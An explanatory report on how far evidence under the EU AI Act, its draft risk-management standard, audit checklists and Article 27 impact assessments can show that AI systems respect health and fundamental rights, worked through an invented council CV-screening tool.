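# How far AI systems can be shown to respect health and fundamental rights

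## What the law requires to be shown, and who must show it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin to apply in stages. Its aims under Article 1 include ensuring "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, equal treatment, free expression and access to a court.

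The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Most other AI systems face few duties or none. High-risk systems fall in between, and their makers must produce evidence before selling them.

That evidence has to establish something narrower than the aim in Article 1. The Act defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" for high-risk systems "have been fulfilled" (amended text, compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company therefore has to show that its system meets a list of requirements, but does not have to prove directly that the system violates nobody's rights.

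Article 9 comes closest to joining the two. It obliges the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them, add whatever later monitoring reveals, and act on them. Design changes come first, then controls on the risks that design cannot remove, then information and training for users. The residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 contains no figure for "acceptable", and the company makes the first judgement. The duty covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A risk that comes purely from how an employer or a welfare office organises its work may fall outside it.

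### Which systems are high-risk

A system becomes high-risk by one of two routes. The first is through product law, and applies to an AI system that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under a 2026 amendment, AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead.

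The second route is a list, Annex III, of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters. Classification depends on the purpose the maker states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a maker cannot avoid high-risk classification by writing "not for hiring" in the terms of service while its sales material promotes hiring. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

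### Who produces which evidence

The Act divides the work between two main roles. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or uses a system for a high-risk purpose when it was not high-risk before. For example, a company that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider. But if the chatbot's maker had sold it as fit for every purpose, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start, and the maker would have the provider's duties.

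| Step | Who | What the evidence has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | The provider found the foreseeable risks and reduced them to an acceptable level |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | The data suit the purpose, represent the people concerned and have gone through a check for bias |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider designs it, deployer staffs it | People can understand, override and stop the system |
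| Accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | The system performs at an appropriate, declared level and withstands errors and attacks |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider, in some cases with an outside body | The system meets the requirements above |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers | The deployer has worked out whom its own use may harm and what it will do about that |
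| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | Provider and deployer | The system still performs acceptably in use |

For most uses on the list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. Independent organisations called notified bodies are involved in assessing some biometric systems, as well as products covered by other laws that require their involvement. The company that provides the CV-ranking tool therefore gathers the evidence, judges it and signs the declaration itself.

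Article 27 requires an impact assessment only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that hires with the CV tool must therefore write one, but the supermarket chain does not have to.

The provider collects its evidence in technical documentation, which it must draw up "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance. National market surveillance authorities can demand to see it. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain it through those authorities if they need it for their work, but a rejected job applicant has no general right to read it.

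### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider may decide that its own system, though on the list, is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
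- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing documents.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The CV-ranking tool therefore does not qualify, for two reasons. Ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and judging applicants from their personal data is profiling. Adding a human reviewer would not change this, since the European Commission holds that human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, interprets the Commission's draft as leaving a substantial proportion of AI uses in human resources outside the exemption. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according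 to the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026).

A provider that claims the exemption does not have to test for harm. If one of the four conditions holds, the European Commission foresees no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous, and it accepts that "certain risks might remain". The exemption relies on the kind of task as a guide to the likely size of the risk, so it is only as reliable as the provider's description of the task. The provider must write down its reasoning before sale, enter the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to an authority on request. The 2026 amendment kept the database entry but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds, so an outsider can now look up which condition a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

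### Why health and rights fit together badly

The Act requires a single process to cover both health and rights, although the two come from different branches of law. The health requirement comes from product safety law, where regulators of toys, lifts and medical devices use accident records, laboratory tests and clinical trials to assess how often a product injures people and how badly. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which matches what these regulators assess.

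Rights come from constitutional law, where courts usually ask whether an interference with a right was justified. To decide, a court asks whether the law provided for the interference, whether it left the essence of the right intact, and whether it was proportionate to a legitimate aim. For example, in the 2026 amendment, the EU's legislators accepted that the new ban on "nudification" apps interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defended the ban by pointing to the people it protects and to its limits, without citing a rate or a threshold. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and leaves consensual images alone.

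The same difference appears in the definition of a "serious incident", which a provider must report. For health, the definition covers outcomes that a doctor can usually establish, namely a death or serious harm to a person's health. It also covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Infringement is a legal conclusion, so a provider may not know that it has an incident to report until a court has ruled.

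A system can also violate a person's rights even when its average results are good. A medical device that injures a few patients may still be acceptable because it helps many more, but a woman whom a hiring tool rejected because of her sex has a claim of her own, however fairly the tool treated everyone else. Health and rights do overlap somewhat, since the Charter also protects bodily integrity and access to health care, so an injury can be a rights violation as well.

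Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University is among the scholars who think the combination can work. She argues that the Act's novel idea of a "risk to fundamental rights" may give rise to a "human rights risk-based approach", and proposes ways to put it into practice, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers have not yet tried this approach under the Act, because the high-risk duties have not begun.

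### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the duties for listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

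The legislators' main reasons were that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A CV-ranking tool that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 and stays as it is might never need a file. If developers update a system every few weeks, whether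 it remains exempt will depend largely on what authorities count as a significant change.

### Other laws with similar demands

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already applies. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to fundamental rights and to physical and mental wellbeing, and to undergo an independent audit every year. These duties concern the effects of a whole service on society, whereas the AI Act starts from a single system and its stated purpose. The European Parliament and Council made the platform's risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for judging AI built into such a platform.

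The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", a term that includes effects on public health and fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. For example, it asks each provider to name who oversees, who owns, who monitors and who independently checks each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment at length. Following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Commission has begun supervising providers and has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

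The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It commits states to ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified and reduced, but largely lets them choose how. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

New York City has a much narrower rule, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark and does not cover health, privacy or disability. However, it requires employers to publish figures, which the AI Act does not require for the same tool.

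### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

"No harm has been shown" can mean only that nobody has found evidence of harm, perhaps because nobody looked. It can also mean that there is evidence against harm, because someone looked in a way that would probably have revealed harm above a stated size and found none.

Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool on 300 patients and none is harmed. If the tool harmed 1 patient in 100, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the record is fair evidence against a rate that high. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 500, which would produce the same record about 55% of the time. As a rule of thumb, zero harms in *n* patients supports an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the rate of harm, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a harm. Even that assumes that staff would notice each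 injury and that future patients resemble past ones.

The Act pushes providers towards the second kind of evidence where it requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Exempt systems, and old systems that stay on sale, may only ever have the first kind.

For rights the gap is wider, because the people affected often cannot see the harm. An applicant whom a CV tool ranks low sees neither the ranking nor the other candidates, so a lack of complaints proves little. Detecting the harm requires comparing outcomes across groups, which may take data on ethnicity, health or other sensitive matters. The amended Act lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to detect bias, under strict safeguards, but this permission does not oblige them to check for bias. Even if a comparison finds only a small difference between groups, it may still be unclear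 whether the law allows it.

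## Turning a right into claims that can be tested

In an invented example, a city council has 40 clerical jobs to fill and expects about 2,000 applications. It buys a CV-screening tool that scores every applicant, and its recruiters read only the applications from the top-scoring half. The software firm that sells the tool is the provider, and the council is the deployer.

The firm promises in its brochure that the tool "respects applicants' rights". No single test could confirm this, because the promise covers several rights (to equal treatment, to data protection, to an effective remedy) and a tool can violate one while respecting the others. The council has to replace the promise with narrower claims, each specific enough that evidence could show it to be false.

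### What the council would have to check

Some claims are about error rates, such as the claim that the tool screens out qualified women no more often than qualified men. To test this, someone has to decide who is qualified. The council could run a trial in which recruiters read all 2,000 CVs without seeing the scores. Suppose they find 400 qualified women and 400 qualified men, and the tool had screened out 60 of the women (15%) and 40 of the men (10%). The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 9.6 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, the interval would run from about −9 to +19 points, and the council could not tell which group the tool screens out more often.

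Claims that sound technical also have to be made specific before they can be tested. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that "robust" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which changes. For example, a CV-screening tool might give an applicant the same score after she changes the font but a much lower one after she lists a foreign degree.

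Other claims are about procedure, such as that a rejected applicant can contest the result. The council can check much of this without statistics. It can check whether the rejection letter mentions the tool, whether there is an address to write to, and whether the person who answers has the authority to reopen an application. Ten mock complaints would give some idea of whether that person ever uses that authority. These checks would not settle whether the remedy is "effective" in the legal sense.

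The council also relies on the claim that next year's applicants will fare as well as those in the trial. The trial's results support this only while the tool, the jobs and the applicants stay much the same. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot whose operator rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks. The rate of made-up answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, and the operator did not reassess the system.

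Finally, the council has to claim that any interference with applicants' rights is justified, which is a matter of legal judgement.

### The test for limiting a right

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit on a right must have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. Its aim must be either a general interest that the EU recognises or the protection of other people's rights.

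Courts mostly apply this test to laws and decisions of public authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has advised lawmakers on applying it in publications including *Guidance for co-legislators* (2025). The test needs some adaptation for a purchased tool. The Charter binds public bodies when they implement EU law, whereas the same rights mostly apply to private companies through statutes on equality and data protection.

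| Step | Question about the CV tool | What a measurement can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Does a clear rule allow the council to score applicants this way? | Nothing |
| Essence of the right | Does a rejected applicant keep any real way to challenge the decision? | How often complaints lead to a new decision |
| Legitimate aim | Does the law accept faster hiring as a reason? | Whether slow hiring is a real problem |
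| Necessity | Would something less intrusive work as well? | How the tool compares with the alternatives |
| Proportionality | Do the benefits justify the burden on applicants? | The size of the benefits and of some burdens |

Measurement helps most with necessity. Suppose recruiters need 300 hours to read every CV and 150 hours with the tool. If a short form asking about the three required qualifications would cut the work to 170 hours, the council will struggle to argue that it needs to score people's whole careers. But measurement cannot determine whether those 20 extra hours matter.

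With proportionality, the council would have 150 saved hours on one side. On the other it would have 20 more qualified women screened out than men, plus whatever applicants lose when software profiles them. These have no common unit. A judge can still decide and give reasons, but another judge might reasonably decide differently. (Unequal treatment because of sex also has its own, stricter rules, so saved hours might not count as a defence at all.)

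Tests can, however, refute a claim of proportionality more easily than they can establish one. If they show that the tool saves no time and picks applicants no better than chance, the tool does not serve its aim, and there is no benefit to weigh against the interference.

This balancing applies only to qualified rights, which the law may limit. They include data protection, free expression and the freedom to choose an occupation, and they cover most of what a CV tool affects. Absolute rights, most clearly the bans on torture and slavery in Articles 4 and 5 of the Charter, cannot be balanced. Published lists of absolute rights vary. Interreg Greece-Bulgaria's *Charter of fundamental rights* (2025), a checklist for EU-funded projects, lists Articles 1 to 5, 49 and 50. That is probably too many, since the EU's Court of Justice has accepted limits on Article 50, the right not to be tried twice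 for the same offence.

Absolute rights matter more for other systems. In *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) singles out decisions on who gets asylum as a sensitive use of AI. If a system used in those decisions contributed to sending someone back to be tortured, good results for everybody else would not excuse it. Officials still have to estimate probabilities, because Article 19 of the Charter forbids removing a person to a country where there is a "serious risk" of torture, but they may not weigh that risk against any benefit.

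### The draft standard on risk management

Unlike the Charter, the AI Act approaches rights through risk. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, for the risk management that Article 9 requires. Their May draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), applies product safety methods to health, safety and fundamental rights alike. Like the Act, it treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

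The provider first sets its risk acceptability criteria, the rules for how much residual risk it will accept. It then describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, looks for hazards (possible sources of harm) and works out how each could harm someone. For the CV tool, the hazard might be training data from a mostly male workforce. In the risk scenario, the model learns to give lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment. The hazardous situation is that a woman who took parental leave applies, and the harm is that no recruiter reads her CV.

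Next the provider estimates the risk and compares it with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the provider adds controls in a set order of preference and verifies them. It then evaluates the remaining risks, first individually and then together. Testing supports this process, and after the sale the provider keeps collecting information that may lead it to revisit the process.

The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider could tolerate a 1-point gap between qualified women and men, and another a 5-point gap. If both justified their choices and followed the procedure, no figure in the draft would show that either was wrong.

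The result also depends on what counts as the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) raise this difficulty about probability in general in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. If the tool wrongly screens out 1 applicant in 100, each person's risk is 1%. Among 2,000 applicants, it would wrongly screen out about 20, and the chance of wrongly screening out at least one is practically 100%. A provider could truthfully report either percentage as the risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" if providers are free to choose the method, since they have an incentive to choose one that makes the risk look low.

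An annex of about five pages on fundamental rights covers how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for what courts applying the Charter call "interferences" with them. But the annex is informative, meaning that it only gives guidance, so it does not oblige a provider to go through the steps of Article 52(1).

CEN and CENELEC may still change the text. The drafting committee finalised a version in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and the public enquiry began in May. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July. The German enquiry ran until 11 November, according to DIN's catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026), and no overall result was public by early December.

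If the enquiry result is positive, the standard can be published without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted this temporary measure to speed up the AI standards. It defers comments from the enquiry to the next version, so someone who objected this summer to how the draft handles rights may see no change in the first edition.

### From legal duties to a list of checks

A provider that follows this process still needs to know what to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) combines the seven principles in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI with four duties from the Act: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It divides these eleven requirements into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 verification activities from international standards, data protection law,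 an auditors' manual, research papers and other sources.

Each of the 66 activities is either a control, which covers processes, documents and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. Only 13 are tests. One test is to check whether someone has applied fairness metrics, numbers that compare a system's results across groups, but it does not specify what the metrics should show. A separate draft standard, prEN 18283, deals with bias. Only one activity, a control, addresses fundamental rights as such. It reads "Assess whether system design aligns with fundamental rights", which restates the question the assessor started with.

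The emphasis on process comes partly from the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and classifies 27 of them (31%) as directly addressing a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data. The other 60, including all 18 in Article 9, call for a process or a document. The 31% is a rough figure because the sorting was done by four AI specialists from one institution, who agreed least about which requirements were AI-specific.

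Buscemi and colleagues tried their list on one real system, a tool for detecting cyberattacks on in-vehicle networks, which they are analysing with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Under "Fairness & Non-Discrimination", they record that the attack data were balanced so that detection performance would be representative. This is sensible engineering, but it concerns attacks, not people, so a reader who saw only the heading might wrongly think Scania had evidence of equal treatment.

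The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Balanced attack data may be valid evidence of reliable detection, but not of non-discrimination. Stating that the requirement hardly applies to this system, and explaining why, would have been more informative.

The council could make the same mistake with a test that looks far more relevant, such as whether the firm trained its tool on equal numbers of CVs from women and men. A tool that passes may still mark down career gaps and so disadvantage women. To find out whether it does, the council would need evidence closer to the right itself, such as the scores of matched applicants who differ only in sex or in having taken parental leave.

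The Scania case shows that people can fill in the list for a complicated system, but nobody compared the results with an independent assessment, so the case is not evidence that filling it in uncovers violations. Buscemi and colleagues call the list neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Their main argument for it is that without a shared list, different countries and companies will check the same legal duty in very different ways.

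### From a list of checks to code

Paul and Nandy want the checks to run automatically. They went through the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and asked whether an engineering team could implement each one, as written, for a system built on a language model. For the requirements a team could not implement, they wrote criteria that a computer can mark as passed or failed. The 43 criteria cover data, outputs, human oversight, robustness, risk and record-keeping, and are checked before each release and while the system is in use.

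To do this they had to turn vague words into numbers. The Act demands an "appropriate" level of robustness, for which they use this rule:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The claimed level comes from the provider's own technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, in future, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims that its chatbot withstands 95% of attacks, and the tolerated drop is 3 points, the threshold is 92%, which is above a floor of 90%. A provider that claims only 85% still has to meet the 90% floor. The floor therefore sets the threshold for a weak system, and someone still has to choose it.

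To test for bias in written answers, they keep a question fixed, change one detail about the person asking, such as age band or nationality, and compare eight features of the replies. These include how cautious the advice is, how much it hedges and how hard it is to read. The system passes if no feature differs significantly between groups. Construct validity is doubtful here too, since simpler wording for older customers could be condescending or considerate. A company that runs few comparisons will also detect few differences, so it may pass only because its test was too small.

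Paul and Nandy evaluated the code on two company systems: the advisory chatbot mentioned above, which falls under the Act's rules on creditworthiness, and a generator of marketing text. A manual audit by lawyers and engineers had confirmed eight problems in the chatbot and four in the generator, and the code found all twelve. Testing the chatbot with the code took 18 hours of labour, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged, while the manual audit took 72. One finding came from asking the chatbot 500 questions that varied only the customer's implied demographics. Three of the eight features of its answers differed significantly, most strongly how it presented risk and how firmly it made recommendations.

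That is good evidence that the code can save auditors time, but weaker evidence that a passing system complies with the law. The test covered only two systems, and Paul and Nandy report no false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that the twelve problems are failures under their own reading of the Act. They also warn that a pass certifies only that a system meets the criteria and thresholds somebody put into the code.

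### Who should choose the numbers

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and only a judge can establish it. They see a use for standards that define measures, terms and procedures, but object to standards that choose which definition of fairness applies, fix the trade-off between fairness and performance, or set a pass mark for fairness, which in their view amounts to deciding how much discrimination to accept.

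One example comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which has compared ways of scoring facial recognition across groups. One system might make errors on 3% of people in each of four groups, while another makes errors on 1% in three groups and 9% in the fourth. Both average 3%. Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served would reveal the difference, but small changes in the test can alter that measure a lot. An engineer might prefer the average because it is more stable, and would then miss the high error rate in the fourth group.

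Other scholars also trace the difficulty to the Act's subject matter. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, Almada and Petit (2025) examine the tensions that arise when one law pursues both product safety and fundamental rights. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) attribute the problems of risk regulation mainly to the type of risk involved.

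Paul and Nandy do not dispute that the Act leaves the threshold open. Their best reply is that somebody has to pick one before a system can pass or fail, and that a threshold written down with its reasons is easier to challenge than one in an auditor's head. This limited argument seems right, because most providers of hiring tools will assess themselves and would otherwise often use a threshold they don't disclose.

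Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a different argument, that standards for reducing the dangers of high-risk AI have to take rights into account because those dangers include violations of rights. Such a standard could also teach developers what the rights require, which many have never had to consider. Ho-Dac, who was a volunteer expert on France's AI standards committee, accepts some of the criticism of how standards are made and thinks lawmakers must still defend rights themselves.

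The critics can answer that an official standard lends authority to whatever measure it contains. Gornet and Maxwell expect companies to display the measure on which they do well and to stop improving once they are "fair enough". They also expect companies to benefit when the public misreads the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules, as a guarantee. In addition, only people who can see a declared threshold can challenge it, and rejected applicants, who have the most reason to object, usually can't see it.

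Gasiola and colleagues take a middle position. They think quantitative assessment is compatible with rights, provided that it balances potential harm against the system's purpose and puts severity first. But they regard the choice of method as political, so they worry about leaving it to providers.

More specific standards might settle part of the dispute. Tamponi and colleagues propose standards for particular fields and a shared collection of benchmarks and test methods. A standard for hiring tools could specify which groups to compare, how many qualified applicants a test needs and how to report the uncertainty, all of which Gornet and Maxwell could probably accept. It would still not settle whether a 2-point gap between women and men is tolerable. Under the current draft of prEN 18228, the firm that sells the council its tool would decide that.

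## Carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment covers how one organisation's use of a system may affect people. For example, a city council that plans to use a CV-screening tool knows that it will read only the top-scoring half of the applications and that many local applicants trained abroad, but the firm that sells the tool may not. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require the council to write an assessment before it first uses the tool.

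### Who has to write one

Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess every high-risk system on the Annex III list that they use, except those for critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Public services include education, health care and housing, according to the Act's preamble. Other companies must assess only the systems they use for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

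Article 27 also leaves out AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A public hospital may therefore need no assessment for software that reads X-rays, but it does need one for software that triages emergency patients, because the Act lists triage as a high-risk use.

The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has made. A software provider could give the same assessment to fifty councils, and Article 27 has no test for how similar their cases must be. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a civil society paper, criticises the article for its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards".

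### The six required items

*Article 27* sets out what the assessment must contain. For the council, it might look like this:

| Required item | What the council might write |
| --- | --- |
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool scores every application for clerical jobs, and recruiters read the top half |
| How long and how often | Three recruitment rounds a year for two years |
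| Who is likely to be affected | All applicants, especially women with career breaks, disabled people and people with foreign diplomas |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The tool screens out qualified women more often than qualified men |
| How human oversight will work | Two named recruiters can override a score |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The head of personnel suspends the tool, and a complaints officer reopens applications |

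Most of this is description that a competent manager could write in a day or two. The fourth row is much harder to complete. The council must take into account the information that the provider supplies with the tool, but Article 27 does not require the council to run its own trial. If the council relies on that information alone, it will learn only about the harms that the provider looked for.

The list also does not require the council to rate the risks, compare the tool with a less intrusive alternative or explain why any interference with a right is proportionate. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the article does not require this.

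Article 27 also does not set a level of risk at which the council must abandon its plan to use the system. *Article 27* requires the council to send its results to the market surveillance authority, using the official template, but the council does not have to wait for a reply. Data protection law is stricter. An organisation whose data protection impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. However, Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

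Many deployers will have to write both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment, because a system that profiles people usually needs both. The rights assessment then "shall complement" the data protection assessment. Some copies of the Act contain a longer version of *Article 27* that lets a deployer cross-refer to the data protection assessment or include the relevant parts of it. This saves work but also makes it easier to treat the rights assessment as an appendix.

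### The draft template

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, published a draft of the official template on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes the draft as a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). FRA, the EU's rights agency, contributed to the draft. An explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

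Anyone may comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. They had until 4 December to volunteer, so the results are not yet available. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an automated online form.

In April 2025, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) had already asked the Commission to hold a meaningful public consultation while developing the template and to publish guidance on carrying out the assessments. The consultation and the notice partly meet both requests.

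*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) argues that a questionnaire is not enough by itself. Questions can help the council notice that women with career breaks may lose out, but the council also needs a way to judge how serious the problem is and whether a change to the tool has made it less serious.

### Rating each right separately

Mantelero's method is available in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research department published it in May 2026, with a notice that it is not official EU guidance. It does not bind the council and may already be slightly out of date. Rijo (2026) points out in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the note's web sources are from early 2024 and that it does not mention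 the 2026 amendment to the Act.

The assessor first describes the system and its context and identifies which Charter rights it could affect. For each of those rights, the assessor then makes four judgements:

- how probable the harm is
- how many of the people concerned it could reach (exposure)
- how bad it would be (gravity)
- how hard it would be to overcome (effort)

Probability and exposure determine the likelihood, while gravity and effort determine the severity. Likelihood and severity are then combined into one overall risk level for that right: low, medium, high or very high. The assessor then chooses measures to reduce the risk and rates the remaining risk.

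The method has no numeric scores, and the assessor never averages across rights. Suppose a system poses a very high risk to one right and a low risk to four others. Coding the levels from 1 to 4 and taking the mean would give 1.6, between low and medium, which would hide the very high risk. The arithmetic would also be dubious, because the step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from high to very high. More fundamentally, good data protection does not compensate a woman whom the tool rejected because of her sex.

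A milder version of the same problem remains within each right. The assessor still has to combine four rough judgements into one, so a grave harm to very few people can get the same overall level as a slight harm to many. Readers of the assessment should look at the four judgements as well as the overall level.

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has promoted a similar approach. Mantelero led the working group that developed its model, and in October 2026 the authority released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A related 64-page form, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, combines the rights assessment with a data protection assessment.

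### Two assessors and one CV tool

The council's assessors can start from its trial, which found a 5-point gap between qualified women and men (confidence interval about 0.4 to 9.6). Suppose the council asks a personnel officer and an equality lawyer to rate the tool independently for two possible harms. The first is that it disadvantages women. The second, which concerns the right to data protection, is that it analyses applicants' whole careers when a short form about three required qualifications would do.

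| Judgement | Equal treatment: officer | Equal treatment: lawyer | Data protection: officer | Data protection: lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Exposure | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Gravity | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Effort | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Overall (roughly combined) | Medium | High | Medium | High |

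On equal treatment, the officer points out that the true gap could be under 1 point and thinks it mainly affects women with career breaks. The officer adds that a woman who loses out has missed one job and can apply for others. The lawyer replies that 5 points is the best estimate, and that most women who apply could be at risk because nobody has shown that career breaks are the only cause. She regards sex discrimination by a public employer as serious in itself, and as hard to put right because the women affected rarely find out.

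The officer and the lawyer agree that the data protection problem affects practically everyone, because the tool profiles all 2,000 applicants. But the officer thinks the profiling might well be necessary, does little harm and is easily undone by deleting the profiles. The lawyer thinks the short form makes the profiling hard to defend, and that deleting a profile does not give a rejected applicant another chance.

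The lawyer and the officer have the same data and neither has made a mistake, but they disagree about how to count the people at risk and how much a lost opportunity matters. The lawyer's ratings would probably lead the council to change the tool before using it, while the officer's might lead it to buy the tool and monitor the results.

They could disagree again about whether a change has worked. Suppose the firm stops the tool from using career breaks, and in a second trial with another 400 qualified women and 400 qualified men, it screens out 12% of the women and 11% of the men. The officer wants to lower the rating to "low". But the interval for the new gap runs from about −3.4 to +5.4 points, so the old 5-point gap could still be there. The lawyer could reasonably keep her rating until the council has tested more people.

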